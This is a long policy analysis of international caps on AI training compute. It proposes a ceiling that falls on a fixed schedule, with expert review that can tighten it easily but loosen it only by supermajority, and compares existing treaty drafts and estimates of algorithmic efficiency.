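# AI training-compute ceilings that fall by default, with expert review that can tighten them but not easily loosen them

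## Why a fixed compute ceiling weakens, and the parts of the hybrid design

A training-compute ceiling is the largest amount of computation that an international agreement allows for training one artificial intelligence (AI) model. Several research groups have proposed such ceilings so that states could keep developers from building systems that nobody can control. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so any fixed ceiling permits more capable models every year.

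One answer is to lower the ceiling on a schedule set in the agreement, with no vote needed for each cut. This is the default decline. A body of experts reviews each cut before it happens. An ordinary majority of the reviewers can make the ceiling fall faster (tightening), but slowing or reversing the fall (loosening) takes a supermajority, usually two thirds or three quarters of the votes. A review with these unequal majorities is called a one-way review.

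### What the ceiling counts

Training a model means passing large amounts of data through it while a computer adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it. This takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, which is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Training compute is the total for the whole run. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares that total to the distance a car has travelled; a chip's operations per second would then be the car's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100, an AI chip rated at up to 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A run of 10^24 FLOP would therefore need about 5,300 of these chips for a week, and more in practice, since chips seldom reach their rated speed.

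Proposed ceilings are at or above that size. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Four give numerical ceilings, which range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

### Why treaty drafts limit compute

Negotiators would like to limit capability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley whose draft treaty has the 10^24 ceiling, concedes this in the commentary to the draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). But as MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains, testers can find out what a model can do only once it exists, and by then it may be impossible to contain.

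Barnett (2026), who also works at MIRI, explains why in *The Closing Window*. A trained model is a set of files, around one terabyte for the largest open models, and a state that deleted a dangerous one could hardly prove to its rivals that no copy survived. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a handful of chips can run it afterwards. Inspectors therefore have to watch far more machines, and much smaller ones, after a model is trained than before.

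Compute suits a limit applied before training because developers can estimate a run's total from the model's architecture and the quantity of data, and they already do so to budget for it. Outsiders can check cloud companies' bills, which are based on chip-hours, and the large amounts of power that big clusters draw. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that make compute a practical target, which are that others can detect it, deny access to it and measure it. The survey also reports that governments with compute thresholds in their rules rely on figures from developers themselves, and that chips that meter their own use in a tamper-resistant way still need years of research and development. For now, inspectors are therefore less able than developers to count compute in advance.

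### Why it is an imperfect proxy

Training compute is only loosely related to danger. According to Heim and Koessler, more compute goes with lower prediction error, lower error with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk, but none of these relations is exact. Capability can also arrive suddenly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, which could barely do arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP and then improved sharply, although some researchers attribute such jumps to how testers score answers. A specialised biology model may be dangerous at a small fraction of the compute of a general one. Developers can also shift computation from training to use (inference), or train a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation).

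Proposals also differ on which compute to count. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that techniques applied after the main training run can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute would. The European Union's AI Act adds the compute for such work to the total. Heim and Koessler would leave it out, partly because many firms fine-tune the same model repeatedly. MIRI's draft gives it a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP. A treaty has to choose one method to define its ceiling.

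Heim and Koessler argue that compute is good enough to identify models that deserve a closer look, but generally too crude to determine what developers must then do. This counts against a ceiling, which needs a much more accurate measure because it forbids the training run outright. When compute is a poor proxy for danger, a ceiling can ban a harmless model or allow a dangerous one. MIRI defends a ceiling as a precaution. Nobody knows how many FLOP a catastrophically dangerous system would need, and MIRI admits that its own number is a gamble.

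Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, sets out principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he prefers capability thresholds to a compute cap, and would block the training or release of models that pass certain thresholds without matching gains in safety. He gives no values for these thresholds. Capability thresholds are the more accurate instrument if tests can catch a dangerous model early enough to stop it, and the case for a compute ceiling depends on the fear that they cannot.

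### The effective ceiling

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute produces. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that it improves about threefold a year, which is the bottom of the three- to sixtyfold range that Barnett reports. At that rate, a developer can reach the same capability a year later with a third of the compute.

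The effective ceiling expresses what this does to a treaty. It is the ceiling multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a base date:

effective ceiling after t years = C × g^t

where C is the ceiling in FLOP and g the yearly gain. With C at 10^24 and g at 3, the effective ceiling is 3 × 10^24 after one year and 9 × 10^24 after two. A developer who obeys the limit to the letter in the third year can thus build what would have taken nine times the permitted compute at the start. To keep the effective ceiling level, the agreement would have to divide C by three every year, which brings it to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two.

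MIRI chose 10^24 because it is slightly below the compute used to train some models near the frontier in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). If those models' algorithms are typical of the base date, the effective ceiling passes DeepSeek-R1's compute after about fifteen months and gpt-oss-120B's after about eighteen. MIRI also imagines one to two years between drafting the treaty and its entry into force, and at the threefold annual rate that delay alone would weaken the ceiling by a factor of three to nine.

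*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued past innovations and estimated what share of them researchers could still have discovered under compute caps of various sizes. It found that caps alone would probably not do much to slow the research that erodes the ceiling, though the experiments are growing, and by 2028 a cap around 10^24 FLOP might start to slow progress. MIRI's draft therefore pairs the ceiling with restrictions on research, and MIRI expects monitors to allow only algorithms that predate the agreement. If these restrictions worked, g would stay close to 1 and the ceiling would hardly need to fall. But they would be harder to enforce than the ceiling, because they apply to researchers' work rather than to large buildings full of chips.

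Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years. As chips get cheaper, more developers can afford a run at the ceiling, which makes oversight harder. But cheaper chips do not change what such a run can produce, and they are not part of the formula.

The effective ceiling is useful for analysis, but the treaty's legal limit stays in plain FLOP. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* mentions proposals to use effective compute instead, but these need an agreed measure of performance, and none exists. Heim and Koessler add that scores on a chosen test invite gaming and become available only after training, so effective compute loses the main advantage of plain compute. They advise regulators against using it for now. The FLOP limit therefore has to be lowered in some other way.

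### Two plain remedies

Under a fixed schedule, the agreement specifies future cuts to the ceiling. The main weakness is that the schedule relies on a forecast, so the cuts will be too small or too large if research moves faster or slower than the negotiators expected.

Periodic expert review lets people who know the latest evidence set the compute ceiling. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this the low-tech method. The method's main weakness is that the number stays fixed until the reviewers, or the states behind them, agree to change it, and meanwhile the effective ceiling keeps rising.

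Agreement may be hard to reach. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) predicts that states will continuously renegotiate limits on clusters of chips without built-in controls, because nothing could stop a country with its own chip industry from acting independently. A panel also needs a method for choosing the new number. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests moving the threshold when a model matches an earlier level of performance with less compute, which at least ties the decision to something observable.

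Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators be able to correct even a threshold that moves by rule. Their examples of such rules track the largest current model, so the thresholds would probably rise over time, but the same reasoning applies to one that falls. They point out that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast a threshold might need to fall. If society gets better at handling a given capability, or evidence shows that models of a certain size pose little risk, the threshold should fall more slowly or even rise. A schedule cannot account for such changes, so the hybrid lets reviewers slow or reverse the fall if a larger majority of them agrees.

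### One review cycle

Suppose the ceiling stands at 10^24 FLOP and the schedule cuts it to a third of its previous level every January. The review body has fifteen members, so eight votes make an ordinary majority and ten make two thirds. These figures are invented for illustration.

In July the agreement's secretariat announces the coming cut, to about 3.3 × 10^23. During the autumn the reviewers gather records of the training runs that inspectors monitored, test results from models trained close to the limit, and new estimates of algorithmic efficiency. In November any member may propose to tighten, loosen, or hold. A hold skips or delays the cut without raising the ceiling. In this example it counts as loosening, so it needs ten votes. The table gives the ceiling in January and the effective ceiling on that date, using last January as the base date and assuming that algorithmic efficiency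 tripled in between.

| What happens in November | Ceiling in January | Effective ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Eight members vote to tighten to 2 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^23 |
| No proposal reaches its majority | 3.3 × 10^23 | 10^24 |
| Nine members vote to hold | 3.3 × 10^23 | 10^24 |
| Ten members vote to hold | 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 |
| Ten members vote to loosen to 2 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |

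The scheduled cut is the reversion point, the outcome that takes effect when the body reaches no decision. Under plain expert review, the reversion point would be last year's number, so a divided body would let the effective ceiling triple, whereas the scheduled cut keeps it level. The drawback is that the cut goes ahead even though nine members, three fifths of the body, voted to hold.

Drafters could instead let an ordinary majority approve a hold, in which case the nine votes in this example would have been enough. They also have to say whether a hold delays every later cut or only the one at issue. If members want a hold for only one kind of work, the agreement can provide a carve-out, which lets a named kind of training run exceed the ceiling while the limit falls for all other runs. MIRI's draft invites carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

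### No such ceiling is in force

As of December 2026, no international ceiling on training compute binds any state. Ansari found in April that international proposals for governing compute were still concepts or in early negotiation. The compute thresholds that legislators have enacted impose duties rather than cap compute. The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP triggers duties such as testing and incident reporting. The European Commission may revise the threshold, but the Act has no formula that moves it automatically. A 2023 US executive order required reports on models above 10^26 operations until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

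Diplomacy has produced little that resembles a compute ceiling. The September 2026 summit between Trump and Xi Jinping produced a line for reporting AI emergencies but no agreement to slow down, according to an opinion piece, The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*. Britain wants the G20, the group of the largest economies, to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The principles reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* include human control, transparency and independent verification, but not a limit on compute. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that any global guardrails require American and Chinese participation,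 and Trump has dismissed the need for such guardrails.

The hybrid design is further from practice than the ceilings are. Its ceiling and the power to change it come from treaty drafts, while the expert panel and the threshold that moves by rule come from other proposals. Institutions outside AI provide precedents for unequal majorities and for outcomes that take effect without a vote. No known draft combines all these parts, so any claim about how the whole design would behave has to rest on reasoning from the parts.

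## How published proposals let the ceiling change

Researchers who propose compute ceilings expect their first numbers to go out of date, so they also propose ways to change them. Each proposal has to settle who may change the ceiling, in which direction and by what vote, and what ceiling applies if they make no decision.

Three of the proposals are full treaty texts, and all three start with a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. The earliest is *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023). *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks). MIRI's Technical Governance Team followed in November 2025 with *An International Agreement to Prevent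 the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which shares much of its wording with the *Tentative Draft* but puts different states in charge.

The other two proposals are outlines. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would leave revisions to a panel of experts. David A. Dalrymple would let the ceiling rise a little every day and have experts vote to lower it. His proposed rules, which are meant to prevent a "lab leak" during training, appear in the AI Alignment Forum's *Compute Governance* listing.

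| Proposal | Who may change the ceiling | Vote | Direction | If nobody agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | An agency that states have yet to create | Not specified | Either; lifting it takes compelling evidence | The ceiling stays |
| If Anyone Builds It, ordinary change | Technical staff propose, council approves | Majority of a 15-member council | Either | The ceiling stays |
| If Anyone Builds It, emergency | Director-General for 30 days, then the council | Majority of members voting | Either | The old ceiling returns |
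| MIRI's agreement, ordinary change | Technical body | No veto from any council member | Either | The ceiling stays |
| MIRI's agreement, emergency | Director-General for 30 days, then the council | Consensus | Either | The old ceiling returns |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Expert panel | Not specified | Down, as efficiency improves | The ceiling stays, by implication |
| Dalrymple's rules | A schedule and an expert board | A board vote to lower; majority not specified | Up by schedule, down by vote | The ceiling keeps rising |
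| Hybrid design | A schedule and a review body | Ordinary majority to tighten, supermajority to loosen | Down by schedule, either way by vote | The scheduled cut takes effect |

The three treaty texts set the same numerical ceiling but count operations differently. Miotti defines FLOP as operations at 32-bit precision, so a developer that trains at lower precision, as many do, could argue that its run does not count. The other two drafts count operations both as a 16-bit equivalent and in whatever format the developer used, then take the higher figure. The technical body in MIRI's draft may also revise technical definitions, so it could tighten or loosen the ceiling without changing the number.

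Proposed starting ceilings have changed too. *How to Catch a GPU* lists a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP for a 2025 proposal by Miotti and colleagues, a thousand times the figure he proposed in 2023. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a thousandfold increase in compute equals a little over six years of algorithmic progress.

### Reviews on a calendar

Miotti would have states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ceiling. In his summary of the treaty, he predicts that the ceiling "will need to be lowered over time", but the articles don't require anyone to lower it. According to the articles, dangerous systems will take less compute as algorithms improve, and the conference should discuss changes to the ceiling. They don't specify what majority is needed to adopt a change.

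The treaty gives the power to adjust the ceiling to an international agency but does not create that agency. States promise only to negotiate one in good faith. If the talks took three years and efficiency tripled each year, the effective ceiling would reach 27 times its starting value before anyone had clear authority to lower the ceiling.

Once established, the agency may lift the moratorium if it has compelling evidence that it can safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. Miotti sets no such standard for lowering the ceiling. Loosening is therefore harder than tightening, as in the hybrid, but the obstacle is a standard of proof rather than a larger majority. Miotti gives no procedure for judging the evidence, which weakens the standard. It is also unclear whether "lifted" covers a modest increase. If it means only abolishing the limit, the agency could double the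 ceiling several times without having to show that anything was safe.

MIRI's agreement provides for a review conference every three years. All parties may attend, but amendments take effect only if the Executive Council, a small group of leading states, agrees unanimously. The equivalent conferences for the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty are five years apart. MIRI chose a shorter interval because AI changes quickly, and concedes that even three years may be too long. If efficiency tripled every year, it would improve 27-fold between conferences. MIRI relies on its restrictions on research to keep the gain well below that, and on a technical body that can change the thresholds between conferences.

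To help experts choose a new ceiling, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that the panel follow a broad set of capability tests, which would show when models need less compute for the same performance. The proposal does not use the tests as the limit, because they can miss dangers nobody thought to look for. It also calls for a substantial safety margin while testing remains imprecise, and leaves the choice of tests to further research.

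The proposal cites the EU AI Act as a precedent for changing the ceiling quickly, because the Act lets the European Commission update its compute threshold without a vote of the full Parliament. But the Commission acts for states that have already accepted common institutions and a common court, and its threshold decides which developers have extra duties. A panel that could forbid training runs in the United States and China would need far more authority. The proposal's discussion of thresholds does not explain how the panel would vote or who could overrule it.

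The two treaty drafts from 2025 cover voting at length but leave the method of setting the ceiling fairly open. Both let technical staff test models trained below the ceiling to see whether it needs revising. MIRI's agreement also requires developers to report every training run above 10^22 FLOP, partly so that the staff can track algorithmic progress that occurs despite the restrictions. A review body in the hybrid would need the same information to judge whether the schedule is too fast or too slow.

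### The thirty-day emergency power

Both 2025 drafts let the Director-General, who heads the technical staff, act alone to change the ceiling immediately if "inaction poses a security risk". The change lasts thirty days, after which it needs the Executive Council's approval.

In the If Anyone Builds It draft, the council has fifteen members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten others that serve two-year terms. Members first seek consensus. If they haven't reached it after 24 hours, they vote, and the change stands if a majority of those present and voting support it. Ten members make a quorum, so if only ten attend and all of them vote, six states could confirm a new ceiling for the whole world.

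MIRI's council starts with two members, the United States and China, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement says it may never have more. The council acts by consensus and each member has a veto, so either government can end an emergency cut by itself. Any state that joins later will also have a veto, and MIRI keeps the council small so that fewer governments can hold up a change.

MIRI presents the consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to relax the thresholds, since neither government can raise the ceiling without the other's agreement. But the rule also prevents either government from lowering a ceiling that is too high on its own. This seems partly deliberate, because MIRI also warns that overzealous actors could impose misguided restrictions on the public for little benefit.

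Neither draft limits the emergency power to lowering the ceiling. The security-risk condition fits a cut much better than an increase, but a Director-General could claim that a government urgently needed a larger model to defend its networks. Drafters who want the power to allow only cuts would have to say so in the text.

They would also have to decide whether the Director-General may reissue the same cut after it lapses, which Article III of each draft leaves open. A determined Director-General could perhaps keep the ceiling down by renewing the order every month. Under the book draft, the council could respond by dismissing the Director-General by a two-thirds majority. Under MIRI's agreement, dismissal appears to need both governments' consent, though either might be able to veto the new order as soon as it came out.

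Changes that are not urgent follow a different route. In the book draft, the technical staff propose a new ceiling and a majority of the council approves it, which means eight votes if everyone attends. Raising and lowering the ceiling require the same majority. The draft gives the council no power to change the ceiling on its own initiative, so the staff's control over proposals gives the Director-General considerable influence over both increases and decreases.

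MIRI's text is less clear about whether the technical body can change the ceiling itself. Under Article III it proposes changes, but under Article XIV it may make them, subject to the council's veto. If Article XIV governs, a new ceiling takes effect unless a member objects. If the council did nothing, an ordinary cut would then stand, but an emergency cut would lapse after thirty days.

### When the vote fails

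Suppose the ceiling is 10^24 FLOP and researchers discover a method as valuable as the transformer, the design behind most current language models. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer reduced the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2. Under MIRI's agreement, the Director-General could respond by lowering the ceiling to about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so that developers using the new method could reach roughly the same capability as the old ceiling allowed before the discovery.

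Thirty days later, one of the two governments refuses its approval, and the ceiling goes back to 10^24. Researchers still know the new method, so the effective ceiling is now 7.2 × 10^24, and the restored limit provides less safety than it did before.

In the hybrid, a scheduled cut does not need a vote, so a failed vote cannot undo it. With the schedule from the earlier example, the ceiling would fall to 3.3 × 10^23 in January even if the reviewers agreed on nothing. Assuming no other gains in efficiency, the effective ceiling would then be 2.4 × 10^24. That is a third of what MIRI's rule would leave, but still more than twice the level before the discovery, because no fixed schedule can anticipate a sudden advance. Another cut a year later would lower the effective ceiling to 8 × 10^23. If a hold counts as loosening, opponents would need ten of fifteen votes to stop the January cut, whereas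 they need only one of two to end the emergency cut under MIRI's agreement.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to MIRI, whose agreement has other ways to stop a dangerous run. Every training run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side may refuse. A government that failed to get a lower ceiling could therefore block runs one at a time. If it blocked all of them, the practical limit would be 10^22, a hundredth of the legal ceiling. Its rival would probably retaliate, so blocking runs would hurt both governments, but the threat might persuade the rival to approve the lower ceiling.

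The technical body can also pause a run, or a whole class of runs, when monitoring reveals worrying capabilities, until it considers it safe to continue. This is closer to a one-way power than anything in the rules on the ceiling, because a pause can only restrict training and has no thirty-day limit. A council member could presumably veto a pause.

These powers do not cover runs below 10^22 FLOP, which developers may carry out without reporting. If efficiency tripled every year, such runs would match the original ceiling after a little more than four years. The agreement would still need a working procedure for lowering its thresholds, unless the restrictions on research held.

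The two drafts also have opposite defaults for individual runs just below the ceiling. In the book draft, a run is approved if the agency does not respond to the developer's report within thirty days, although the agency can give notice that it needs longer. In MIRI's agreement, no run may begin until the inspectors approve it. Changing the default for training runs did not require a new institution, and drafters could change the default for the ceiling in the same way.

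### Carve-outs and the two-thirds rule

Among the treaty texts, only the *If Anyone Builds It* draft treaty requires a supermajority to relax a limit on training, and the requirement applies to carve-outs. Its Article IV lets the agency exempt the same kinds of activity as under MIRI's agreement if two thirds of the council vote for the exemption and the Director-General considers the activity safe. An exempted run may exceed 10^24 FLOP under the agency's oversight. A carve-out can also give runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP a presumption of approval.

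With all fifteen members voting, a carve-out needs ten votes but raising the ceiling for everybody needs only eight, so the narrower exception is harder to pass. Nine states that wanted to train a large medical model could not get a carve-out, but they could raise the general ceiling above the size of that model if the technical staff agreed to propose it. In the hybrid, drafters would have to set the two majorities together. If loosening the ceiling takes ten votes and a carve-out only eight, members will look for carve-outs broad enough to have the same effect. Members will try to raise the ceiling when they need only a carve-out if carve-outs are harder to pass.

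Under MIRI's agreement, the technical body authorises carve-outs that the Director-General considers safe, and any council member may veto them. The agreement has no two-thirds rule, but with a council of two, a two-thirds vote would need both governments to agree. The veto differs from such a vote only when a government stays silent, because the carve-out then goes ahead.

Dalrymple sets the strictest conditions for exceeding a ceiling. A run above his ceiling may proceed only if its developers convince a supermajority of the expert board that their safety mechanisms are adequate, and if the representatives of all the participating states, who have the final decision, also agree. His rules are also harder to get around than the treaty texts. His ceiling counts the computation behind earlier models that supplied training data, so a developer could not avoid it by training a small model on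 the outputs of a large one.

### A ceiling that rises by default

Dalrymple proposes two thresholds that rise by default, whereas the hybrid's ceiling falls. Inspectors must oversee a run above the lower threshold while it takes place, and a run above the higher one needs special permission. Both thresholds rise by a small amount every calendar day, on a schedule fixed in advance, because he wants to avoid a sudden jump in capabilities when a pause ends. After a discovery that makes training more efficient, a neutral international board of experts can vote to lower the thresholds through a very rapid but formal procedure.

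He does not propose a daily rate. At an illustrative rate of 0.1 percent a day, the ceiling would grow by 44 percent in a year. If the board also lowered it to match every gain in efficiency, the effective ceiling would grow by the same 44 percent. If the board never agreed on a change and efficiency tripled, the effective ceiling would grow to more than four times its starting level. The hybrid's schedule would hold the effective ceiling level in the same year, without a vote.

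The board might also have trouble deciding when to act. A discovery as important as the transformer would clearly justify a vote, but much progress comes from small improvements, none of which may seem important enough to justify one. Over several years, these improvements could add up to more than a single large discovery.

Dalrymple's choice makes sense if safety research is likely to advance steadily enough for developers to handle slightly larger models each year. Experts then need to step in only when training efficiency improves faster than safety research. Under the hybrid, those who think the world has become safer must assemble a supermajority to slow the ceiling's fall. The choice between the two defaults depends on whether safety methods or training methods are likely to improve faster.

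### How close the proposals come to the hybrid

None of the five proposals combines a default decline with a one-way review. Dalrymple's rules share the most with this hybrid: a schedule, an expert vote and a supermajority for exceptions. But reversing his schedule would not produce the hybrid, because his rules include no vote to slow or pause a decline. The book draft has an expert staff and a supermajority, but it has no schedule and lets an ordinary majority raise the ceiling. MIRI's agreement makes loosening very hard, but it makes lasting cuts equally hard whenever one government objects.

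*How to Catch a GPU*, the broadest comparison of such proposals, examines how inspectors could enforce an agreement and leaves institutional design to future research. It excludes proposals that are mainly about institutions, where a voting rule of this kind would be most likely to appear, so it does not show whether another proposal has put the parts together.

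## The automatic decline: its rate, its steps and its lower limit

Since 2013, the European Union has had an emissions cap that falls without a new vote. Its Emissions Trading System limits the greenhouse gases that power plants, factories and other large emitters may release. The directive behind it lowers the cap by a "linear reduction factor", which is a percentage of a fixed baseline, so the cap falls by the same number of tonnes each year until legislators change the factor. A 2009 law set the factor at 1.74 percent from 2013. A 2018 revision raised it to 2.2 percent from 2021, and a 2023 revision raised it to 4.3 percent for 2024 to 2027 and 4.4 percent from 2028. The 2023 revision also removed 90 million allowances, each covering one tonne of emissions, in 2024 and another 27 million in 2026.

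The EU's emissions cap kept falling between revisions while governments argued about climate policy. A government that wanted a slower decline had to win over a qualified majority of member states and a majority of the European Parliament. A compute ceiling that falls by default would put opponents of a cut in the same position. But the EU requires the same majorities to speed up the decline as to slow it down, so its system has no equivalent of an expert review that can tighten the limit but not easily loosen it.

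A compute ceiling has to fall by a constant proportion each year, rather than by a fixed amount, as the EU's emissions cap does. If a treaty cut a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP by 4.3 percent of its starting value each year, the ceiling would still be at 57 percent of that value after ten years. With efficiency tripling every year, the effective ceiling would by then be almost 34,000 times higher than at the start. A fixed cut big enough to offset the first year's progress would be two thirds of the starting ceiling, and a second cut of that size would take the ceiling below zero.

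### The formula and what a wrong rate does

Let C0 be the starting ceiling and d the factor by which the schedule divides it every year. After t years the ceiling is

C(t) = C0 / d^t

Let a be the actual yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, which the earlier formula called g. The effective ceiling is then

E(t) = C0 × (a/d)^t

If a equals d, the effective ceiling stays level. Suppose negotiators start the ceiling at 10^24 FLOP and set d at 3 because they expect efficiency to triple every year. If efficiency improves sixfold every year, the effective ceiling doubles every year and reaches 8 × 10^24 FLOP after three years. If efficiency only doubles every year, the effective ceiling falls by a third every year, to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP after three years, and the treaty then forbids models much weaker than those it allowed at the start.

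The effective ceiling's growth rate depends only on the ratio of a to d, so a schedule that divides by ten while efficiency improves twentyfold fails as fast as one that divides by three while efficiency improves sixfold. The error also compounds. If negotiators set d at 3 and discover after three years that a is 6, raising d to 6 stops the effective ceiling from growing but leaves it eight times too high, so they also need a one-time eightfold cut. The EU made both corrections to its emissions cap in 2023, when it raised the reduction factor and removed extra allowances.

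### How fast efficiency improves

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. His team fitted a statistical model to data on language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how much less compute developers needed each year to reach the same performance. The study covered pre-training, the long first stage of training on large amounts of text. With updated data, the estimate's 95 percent confidence interval is 1.5 to 64. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six, citing a 2024 study.

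*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate that compute efficiency improves by a factor of about six each year. It places 179 models on one scale of capability, using results from 38 benchmarks (standard tests). It then compares larger and smaller models within three families of Meta's open Llama models. The models in each family share a training recipe, so the differences between them show how much extra compute raises capability. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Among leading models, better methods alone raised capability by about 0.297 units a year. The yearly gain in efficiency is therefore a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 5.9.

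The range around this estimate is 1 to 50, mainly because the three families give different results. Llama 2 implies a fourfold yearly gain and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold one, and Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. When they followed the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

The highest figures are for catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after a model first reaches it. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that this compute fell 16- to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025. The estimate comes from taking a score on an index of ten benchmarks, finding each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and drawing a line through those models. Repeating this for other scores gave a median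 of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of 57-fold.

Results for single scores ranged from about 2 to 30,000. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* took this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable. The commenter also blamed two models with unusually wasteful training, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, but withdrew that objection after a rerun without them gave 16 and 44. Another objection still stands, which is that developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, so later models look more efficient than they are. The post's overall guess for the following year was 20, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

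Ho has since raised his estimate. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026), his best guess is about ten, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, though he says he might answer differently on another day. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gets only 1.6 when data and model size stay fixed. In October 2026, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* found that estimates from different sources still differed by an order of magnitude.

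The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Ho's guess of ten includes post-training, the later stages that teach a model to reason or follow instructions, while his 2024 study left them out. Epoch AI suggests that most of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms, and Gundlach's figure excludes any gain from using more data. It doesn't matter for a treaty whether a model needs less compute because of its algorithm or its data, so a ceiling should use the broader measures, even though they are the least certain.

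Some estimates of algorithmic progress agree even though they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that all come to a factor of roughly three or four a year: Epoch AI's figure for training compute, a guess by Amodei, and a figure from *The Price of Progress* (2025). The last is based on the falling price of running open models, with the part due to cheaper hardware removed. Developers can make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train, so this figure does little to confirm Epoch AI's.

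The table applies a schedule with d = 3 to several of these estimates. Its last column shows how long the ceiling would take to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP if the schedule matched progress exactly.

| Yearly gain (a) | What the estimate covers | Effective ceiling after two years with d = 3 | Years to reach 10^22 with d = a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Fixed data and model size | 0.28 × start | 9.8 |
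| 3 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | Unchanged | 4.2 |
| 6 | Leading models on combined benchmarks | 4 × start | 2.6 |
| 10 | All training, including post-training | 11 × start | 2.0 |
| 16 | Catch-up, median | 28 × start | 1.7 |
| 60 | Catch-up, weighted average | 400 × start | 1.1 |

Catch-up rates may be the right ones to use for the first years of a treaty. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* estimates that leading models in 2025 used 10 to 100 times as much compute as a cap of about 10^24 FLOP would allow. Developers under such a cap would be trying to match existing models, which people could keep using under MIRI's agreement. Developers could train small models on the outputs of large ones. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, a small language model kept 97 percent of a larger one's capabilities with 3 percent of the larger model's training compute.

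At twentyfold progress a year, developers would close a hundredfold gap in about eighteen months. After that they would have no larger model to copy, and efficiency would probably improve more slowly. Negotiators could therefore choose a high d for the first two years and a lower one afterwards, as the EU did when it set different factors for different periods.

### Whether the ceiling itself slows progress

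If a ceiling made it harder to discover better methods, a would fall and the ceiling could decline more slowly. Barnett tested this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate how much compute the experiments took and how fast the hardware was. The inventors of the transformer, for example, needed about 4 × 10^19 FLOP and one machine with eight chips. Nine innovations took almost no compute because they were faster ways to do the same calculation, though some needed many chips to test.

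Researchers could still have developed about half of the 36 innovations if they had been limited to either the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 or eight Nvidia H100 AI chips.

These figures leave out failed experiments, and often the later work that showed an innovation to be useful at large scale. They also leave out post-training and whatever companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret. On the other hand, Barnett expects researchers with little compute to use it more carefully and look for methods that suit small models. His caps also cover everything a researcher computes in a given period, while a training-compute ceiling applies to each run separately. A laboratory could run a hundred experiments of 10^23 FLOP each under a ceiling of 10^24, so the ceiling would slow discovery even less than his results suggest.

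The effect might grow with time. Barnett found that the compute used to develop a typical innovation rose about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that took almost none. If the ceiling fell threefold a year, the ratio of that compute to the ceiling would rise about 7.6-fold a year. But the trend comes from a period when leading laboratories had plenty of compute, and researchers under a ceiling would have good reason to look for innovations that need less.

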